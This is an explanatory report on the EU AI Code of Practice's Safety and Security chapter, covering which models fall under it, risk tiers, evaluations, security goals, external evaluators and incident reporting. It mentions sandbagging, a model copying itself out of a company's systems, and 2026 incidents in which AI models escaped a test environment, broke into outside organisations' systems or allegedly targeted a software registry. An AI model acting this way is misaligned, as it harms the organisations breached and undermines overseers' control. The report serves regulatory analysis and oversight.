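# The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

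## What the chapter is and what legal force it has

The Safety and Security chapter is one of three chapters in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary EU rulebook published on 10 July 2025. It covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market are "providers" under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. They have had binding safety duties under that law since August 2025. The chapter describes a way to meet those duties and to demonstrate this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for providers of all general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI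 Code of Practice*. The safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most capable models.

### Which models fall under it

The AI Act's heaviest duties on models apply only to those "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale as other firms build on the model. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code describe high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

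Under Article 51, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, a model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act adds a proxy that is easier to measure: a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per model parameter per token (roughly, a word fragment) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would just exceed the threshold, at 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

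A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model stays in the category. Releasing a model openly does not remove it from the category either. The Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

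The compute threshold is crude, and the chapter's drafters complained about it on the day of publication. In a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces alongside the text, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a fast way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, but a year later, in the amended Act of July 2026, it was still 10^25.

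### From four duties to ten commitments

Article 55(1), as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, contains four duties for providers of these models:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, sale or use of the model.
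- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The list is too short to give a safety team much guidance. It does not specify which risks to test for, how much testing is enough, or when a risk is too high to go ahead with a release.

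The chapter fills in that detail with ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) first commits signatories, the providers that have signed the Code, to adopting a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how they handle systemic risk. Under Commitments 2 to 4, they identify each model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Commitments 5 and 6 cover safety and security mitigations. The rest deal with reports to the AI Office, responsibility inside the company, serious incidents, and further documentation and publication.

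This arrangement is a form of co-regulation, in which a legislature sets binding duties, and outside experts and the regulated companies help write the detailed rules. A public authority then judges whether those rules are good enough and enforces the duties.

The law requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the chapter sets out the process, and each provider defines the risk tiers used in it. For example, a signatory must assess the risk that its model helps someone build a biological weapon. It must write scenarios for how the harm could come about, evaluate the model, and compare the result with its "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels defined at least by what the model can do. One company might draw its line at a model that gives real help to a novice, another at a model that helps a trained biologist. Under Measure 1.1, each must describe and justify its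 choice in the Framework, together with the mitigations it would need at each tier, but the chapter sets no common figure for how much risk is too much.

The choice of risks is less free. Measure 2.1 obliges every signatory to assess four of them, which an appendix to the chapter specifies:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to carry out attacks with such weapons or materials, or makes the attacks worse.
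- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

These four are a minimum. Under the same measure, signatories compile a longer list of risks that their model might pose and identify which are systemic.

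How much the third layer weakens the other two is disputed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, treat codes and standards under the AI Act as industry self-governance. They argue that wide discretion for providers could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that act on their own for long periods. "Self-governance" is about right for the tiers, but it seems too strong for the first two layers, since providers wrote neither the duty nor the final text of the process.

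### Who wrote it and who has signed

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group with two vice-chairs. The process began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. By the Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, which the drafters then reduced to ten.

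The final version arrived ten weeks after the 2 May 2025 deadline set by Article 56, which governs codes of practice. If no code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows. The political mood had also shifted since the Act was adopted. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) described a "challenging political situation" for the Code, while the Commission was promising to cut red tape and close the innovation gap with Europe's competitors.

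A code also needs an official finding that it is adequate, meaning that it covers the duties in the Act. The Commission gave its opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. It concluded that the Code meets the requirements of Article 56(6), as Digital Policy Alert records, and left a separate assessment to the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board has also confirmed that the Code is adequate. The AI Office and the Board used to assess adequacy together, but under an amendment of July 2026 the Commission now makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

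At the start of August 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies work under the safety chapter. Many are small or specialised firms, and a firm with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, may still sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the chapter as optional for such firms, and the Commission expects those that sign it to name the models they will apply it to.

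### The legal effect of signing

Under the first sentence of Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Signing the Code does not give them a "presumption of conformity", though commentary often says it does. In EU product law, this presumption means that authorities must treat whoever follows the relevant standard as compliant until they can show the opposite. The second sentence of Article 55(2) grants it only for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, and only to the extent that they cover the duties in question. According to Objective A of the chapter, adherence to the Code likewise "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

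A signatory that follows every measure therefore has an officially recognised way to argue that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission could still find a breach. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations", so skipping a measure is not in itself an infringement. However, the signatory would lose the proof it had chosen to rely on and would have to show in another way that it had met the duty.

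The Act's wording leaves unclear whether an adequacy assessment is enough for signatories to rely on the Code. The third sentence of Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, and Article 56(6), as originally adopted, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. An adequacy assessment is a lesser step, but the Commission considers it sufficient.

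The benefits of signing are mainly practical. The Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it promises them more trust and a lighter administrative burden. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the size of a fine. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but a new version binds only those who sign it.

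A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It must report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. It also suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. The Code therefore remains the obvious standard for judging Meta's measures, even though Meta refused to sign it. The same is true of xAI's measures on transparency and copyright.

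### Dates, powers and fines

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It used that year for informal cooperation, and said that it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the July 2026 amendments gave companies more time on the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

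Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. All three models that the drafters gave as examples are in this group. This extension matters less as companies replace their models, which they do every few months.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the new powers by article of the Act. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself and obtain the access it needs. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to taking a model off the market, and Article 101 covers fines. The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool for the public, a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chapter's drafters had called for in 2025. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's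 first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion could be fined up to EUR 3 billion. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), a company can be fined for refusing a request for information, even if it has not breached a safety duty.

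The procedure for fines is not yet final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

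## What a provider must do before releasing a model

Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must complete a full risk assessment under Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the start. The signatory also runs lighter tests, which may be automated, throughout development at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or the first access for outside users. Depending on the results, it may have to investigate further or complete the full assessment early.

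### Identifying and analysing the risks

Besides the four specified risks, the signatory lists other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. The signatory then keeps only the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which could exclude many of them. For example, the appendix includes non-consensual intimate images, but a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities because much weaker models can already produce such images.

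For each risk that remains, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for biological weapons might follow a person with no laboratory training who relies on the model for advice at each stage. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", but the chapter sets no minimum number.

The signatory then gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts. The rest comes from model evaluations, which must meet the standards in Appendix 3. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would have and the tools that the model will have in normal use. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Because refusals can hide a model's abilities,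 testers need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too.

The signatory uses this evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a percentage range with the damage given in euros, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" also satisfies Measure 3.4. This freedom makes the regulator's job harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological evaluations difficult to compare across providers, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, in which selected users get a model on different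 terms.

### The release decision

The signatory next compares the results with its systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined by model capabilities. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's tendency to behave in certain ways. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so a provider whose model passes the top tier has to write a higher one. For risks outside the four specified ones, a signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

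The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its model scores 54%. If users got its earlier models to perform up to ten points better than its own testers had, a sensible margin would lead the company to treat the tier as reached. The chapter contains no formula for the margin, so two companies with the same test result could reach different conclusions.

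A signatory may still release a model that has reached a tier if its mitigations make the risk acceptable. Measure 5.1 gives examples, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks (prompts that get around them) and fine-tuning attacks, which use extra training to remove them. This is hardest for a company that plans to publish its model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can retrain a downloaded copy, and the company cannot recall it.

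Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must not continue developing a model, release it or use it if the risks are unacceptable. This includes further training and use inside the company. The signatory must first reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and it must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must then add mitigations, identify and analyse the risks again, and decide whether they are now acceptable.

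The signatory itself decides whether to release a model, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to approve the release. The Office need not see the Model Report until release day. The Office can use its powers under the Act afterwards, but by then a model with openly published parameters could not be recalled.

### The Framework and the rising standard

The Framework contains a signatory's rules for all these decisions. Besides the tiers, the reasons for choosing them and the mitigations that go with each, Measure 1.1 requires it to describe:

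- the trigger points for lighter tests
- who is responsible for which part of the process
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and how
- how the company updates the document.

For each risk with tiers, the signatory must also forecast in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts give the AI Office some warning of more dangerous models, and the Office can later check their accuracy.

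The company may change its own rules, including the tiers. Every update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office can see if a company raised a tier shortly before a model would have crossed it. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, is a sample that companies can work from, based mainly on the chapter.

The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", and so must the evaluations and the methods for modelling and estimating risk. The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate these risks at a given time. Under the state-of-the-art standard, a company cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use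 the same one. If a university group publishes a better method, the standard can rise before any provider has adopted it.

A third term, "appropriate", gives providers more flexibility. It applies to safety mitigations and scenarios, among other things, and best practice can satisfy it. However, the chapter's recitals (its introductory principles) add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

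The rising standard can also affect models already on sale. Measure 7.6 gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of a reason to reopen a model's assessment, so a test that was good enough for a model in 2025 may not be good enough for it in 2027. The chapter does not say who decides what the forefront is, which weakens the clause. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office on request, so in practice the standard will depend on how closely the Office checks and how well it knows the research.

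### The Model Report

The Framework covers the whole company, while a Model Report covers a particular model, or several if their assessments are hard to understand separately. The central part of the report justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. Under Measure 7.2, the company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For instance, it might write that the justification depends on a filter that blocks most requests for help with pathogens. If a public jailbreak then defeats the filter, the company has to update the report.

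Along with its argument, the report contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, an account of how the company ran and scored the tests, and a comparison of the risks with mitigations in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. For each relevant evaluation, Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of the inputs and the model's outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they can expose a badly built test, such as one in which the model kept refusing and the testers counted the refusals as inability. Random selection also stops the company from choosing flattering examples.

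The report also describes in general terms how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future versions may differ in what they can do. The company must use the report to tell the AI Office about changes that affect risk more widely, such as a new technique that makes training much cheaper, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

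The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and always has unredacted access to the Framework. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company could argue that no summary is necessary, and outsiders would find that hard to contest without seeing the full report.

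Some of a company's most important choices may not stand out in either document. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, but the Office has to know to ask, and the public cannot request them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that deciding when to stop testing, or what counts as a conclusive result, shapes a model's safety, yet nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories, since the Office can compel them under Measure 10.1.

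### Deadlines for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 25 January 2027, under Article 52 of the AI Act, that it has a model with systemic risk. It has no Framework yet and plans to release the model on 1 March. Two deadlines then apply to the Framework. The company must confirm it, meaning that it obtains all the internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification (22 February) and at least two weeks before the release (15 February). The earlier date decides. The full timetable under the chapter looks like this:

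| Latest date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirm the Framework |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office access to it, five business days after confirmation on 15 February |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report if it uses the extension |
| 22 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the full Model Report, if it uses the extension |
| 1 September 2027 | Provide an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
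| 1 March 2028 | Assess the Framework |

A company can pass the Act's compute threshold long before release, and notifying the Commission earlier would make its Framework due earlier. If this company had notified the Commission on 1 December 2026, its Framework would have been due by 29 December.

The company gets the 15-business-day extension to 22 March only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed evaluation results behind the decision, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before the regulator sees them.

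The six-month update applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified. Companies that replace their best model every few months may seldom have to produce one. But a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's safety justification must finish a new assessment and an updated report before it puts the changed version on the market.

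Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess its Framework every year, without exception. Serious incidents, near misses or a major change in how the company develops models can make the assessment due sooner. The company must judge whether the Framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record each time it did not follow its own rules, and why. If the same could happen again, it must plan how to put things right.

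### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 concerns the people who carry out this work. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that a signatory can adopt to satisfy the measure:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
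| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive with no responsibility for that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

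The rule for the monitoring executive addresses a conflict of interest. Without it, a head of product, who gains from an early launch, would have to judge the tests that might delay it. The heads of research and product still own the risks because they control the budgets, staff and schedules that affect how dangerous a model is.

This division resembles the "three lines of defence", an older model in which managers are responsible for the risks, a separate team monitors them and internal auditors check the work of both. Schuett, who applied the model to AI in *AI & Society* before the Code existed, notes that many industries, including finance and aviation, consider it best practice.

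A company that follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed under the chapter to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. A company may organise itself differently, for example by having its head of research also monitor risk, but it then loses this presumption and has to show in some other way that its responsibilities are clear. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, in which one member of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility for oversight.

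The text does not make clear how much freedom this leaves. The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared. The report treats Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and by general principles of EU law such as proportionality, and relates it to practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends priorities for each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

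Assurance may require the most new organisational structures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide it. Internal auditors are standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, and a company can outsource some or all of the work.

The other two measures are looser. Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to a "healthy risk culture". Examples of its indicators are anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities about risks. Because these are only examples, a company does not break the commitment just by running no surveys.

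### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without any of the company's safeguards. Commitment 6 therefore requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. Every goal must cover the outside attacker described in the glossary, a non-state group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. This group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled staff, spies and an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company that expects foreign intelligence services to attack must include them too, although the Code does not name them among the attackers that every goal must cover.

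Appendix 4 lists the protections, including encryption, a register of every stored copy of the parameters, background checks and regular attempts by testers to break in. A company may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As stronger open models are released, more closed models therefore become exempt, though the Act itself still requires their providers to protect them adequately.

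### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of a model they have already assessed. Appendix 2 lets them compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially add to the risk), and no other known difference makes it materially more dangerous. The company must allow a safety margin for what it does not know.

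For a model that qualifies, the company does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report, but it still has to write the report and justify the comparison in it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents this concept as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models.

A reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model without meeting either condition, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore get lighter treatment on the basis of a comparison with a model that nobody assessed under the chapter. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six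 months to find another or to complete everything it had skipped.

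## Outside evaluators and incident reports: the rules and the first cases

The AI Office gets much of its information about a model from the company that made it. Two parts of the chapter reduce the Office's dependence on that company's judgement. Outside evaluators must normally test the model, and the company must report serious incidents within days.

### Testing before release

Under Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to the tests by its own staff. It can do without them in only two cases:

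- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for that risk.
- The company searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified, but still failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified.

A company that goes without outside tests because its search for evaluators failed must treat the lack of those tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the exception in its Model Report. The chapter sets no minimum effort for the search and mentions a public call open for 20 business days only as an example.

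Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company must give them the same kinds of resources as it gives its own testers. These include past test results, computing power, engineering support and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal calculations.

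The chapter suggests a period of at least 20 business days for most tests, which doesn't include any time the company spends looking for evaluators. A company that planned to release a model on 1 March 2027 and allowed 20 business days for a public call and another 20 for testing would have to open the call by 4 January. That schedule leaves no time for public holidays, choosing between applicants or signing contracts.

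The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could collect the test questions and train its next model to pass. Any available evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The company can also have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, so that the Office does not have to rely on the company's account.

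### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, outside testing continues from a model's release until its retirement. The company must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the written reasoning of both where it is available. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are again exempt. The company must publish its criteria for assessing applications, so researchers it would not have approached can apply. The company still chooses among the applicants, and the chapter does not define an adequate number.

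The measure also protects evaluators who find something embarrassing. The company may not retaliate by legal or technical means, for instance by suing them or blocking their accounts, because of their tests or what they publish. They lose this protection if they:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, or mishandle data they come across
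- intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten the company or others
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Because the company writes that procedure, it could try to use it to suppress unfavorable findings. The chapter therefore lets the company delay or block publication for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the findings. The company can exceed this limit only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

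### Who counts as independent

An independent external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The financial condition is the hardest to apply because the chapter gives no figure for how much income from a company makes an evaluator dependent on it. An evaluation firm that earns most of its income from one AI developer depends on that developer, while a university group that accepts a single fee probably does not.

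The AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, participants responded positively but raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The report contains the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, which would include the scoring system if it became formal guidance.

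Two companies have gone further than the chapter requires by letting evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

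OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has brought in more organisations than Anthropic, which has described unusually broad access for one. If OpenAI wanted to count these assessors towards Measure 3.5, it could not normally hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

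Embedded access could cover a gap in the chapter. Appendix 3.5 requires outside tests as part of the full assessment before release, and Measure 3.5 requires outside access after it. Neither places an outside evaluator inside the company while it experiments with an unfinished model, which is when some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened. But an evaluator who relies on a company for daily access to its systems might not qualify as operationally independent. The European AI Office has invited experts to apply for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

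### The deadlines for reporting an incident

Under Commitment 9, signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They must look for them actively, for example in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. The time limit for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
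|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the incident. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. The company may miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

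Suppose a model breaks into a logistics firm's network on 6 May 2027, and its developer learns of the model's involvement on 12 May. The developer's initial report is due by 17 May. If the break-in had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the report would have been due by 14 May. The report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, and what the developer has done or recommends that the authorities do. The developer notes in the report anything it does not yet know.

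If the company files on 17 May and the incident remains unresolved, it owes updates by 14 June and 12 July, because updates can be at most four weeks apart. If it resolves the incident on 22 July, the final report is due within 60 days, by 20 September. That report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done so, but it gains little by delaying, since it keeps sending updates every four weeks until then.

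The company also investigates itself, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation. The chapter's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make companies less reluctant to report.

### The incidents of 2026

The first real cases under the rules came in the months around the start of enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Separately, Anthropic had disclosed by the end of July that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July senior Commission officials responded to both cases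 by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

A third case came to light in September. Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

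Euractiv also mentions a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. The reporting record looks like this:

| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, by late August 2026 |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | None as of 18 September 2026 |
| OpenAI and the German-language website | None as of 18 September 2026 |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Unclear |

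Without the exact filing date and the day OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, one cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach within five days.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, because it reported what seems to be its most serious known incident but not two lesser ones. That is plausible, but three incidents at one company are weak evidence. OpenAI may have disputed the facts of the RubyGems case rather than the meaning of the law. The known cases also cannot show how often companies fail to report, because nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were.

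They do show that the public cannot rely on formal reports to learn of incidents. GovAI points out that recent incidents became public through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and companies whose systems AI agents had breached. Reports under Commitment 9 go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and the chapter does not require anyone to publish them.

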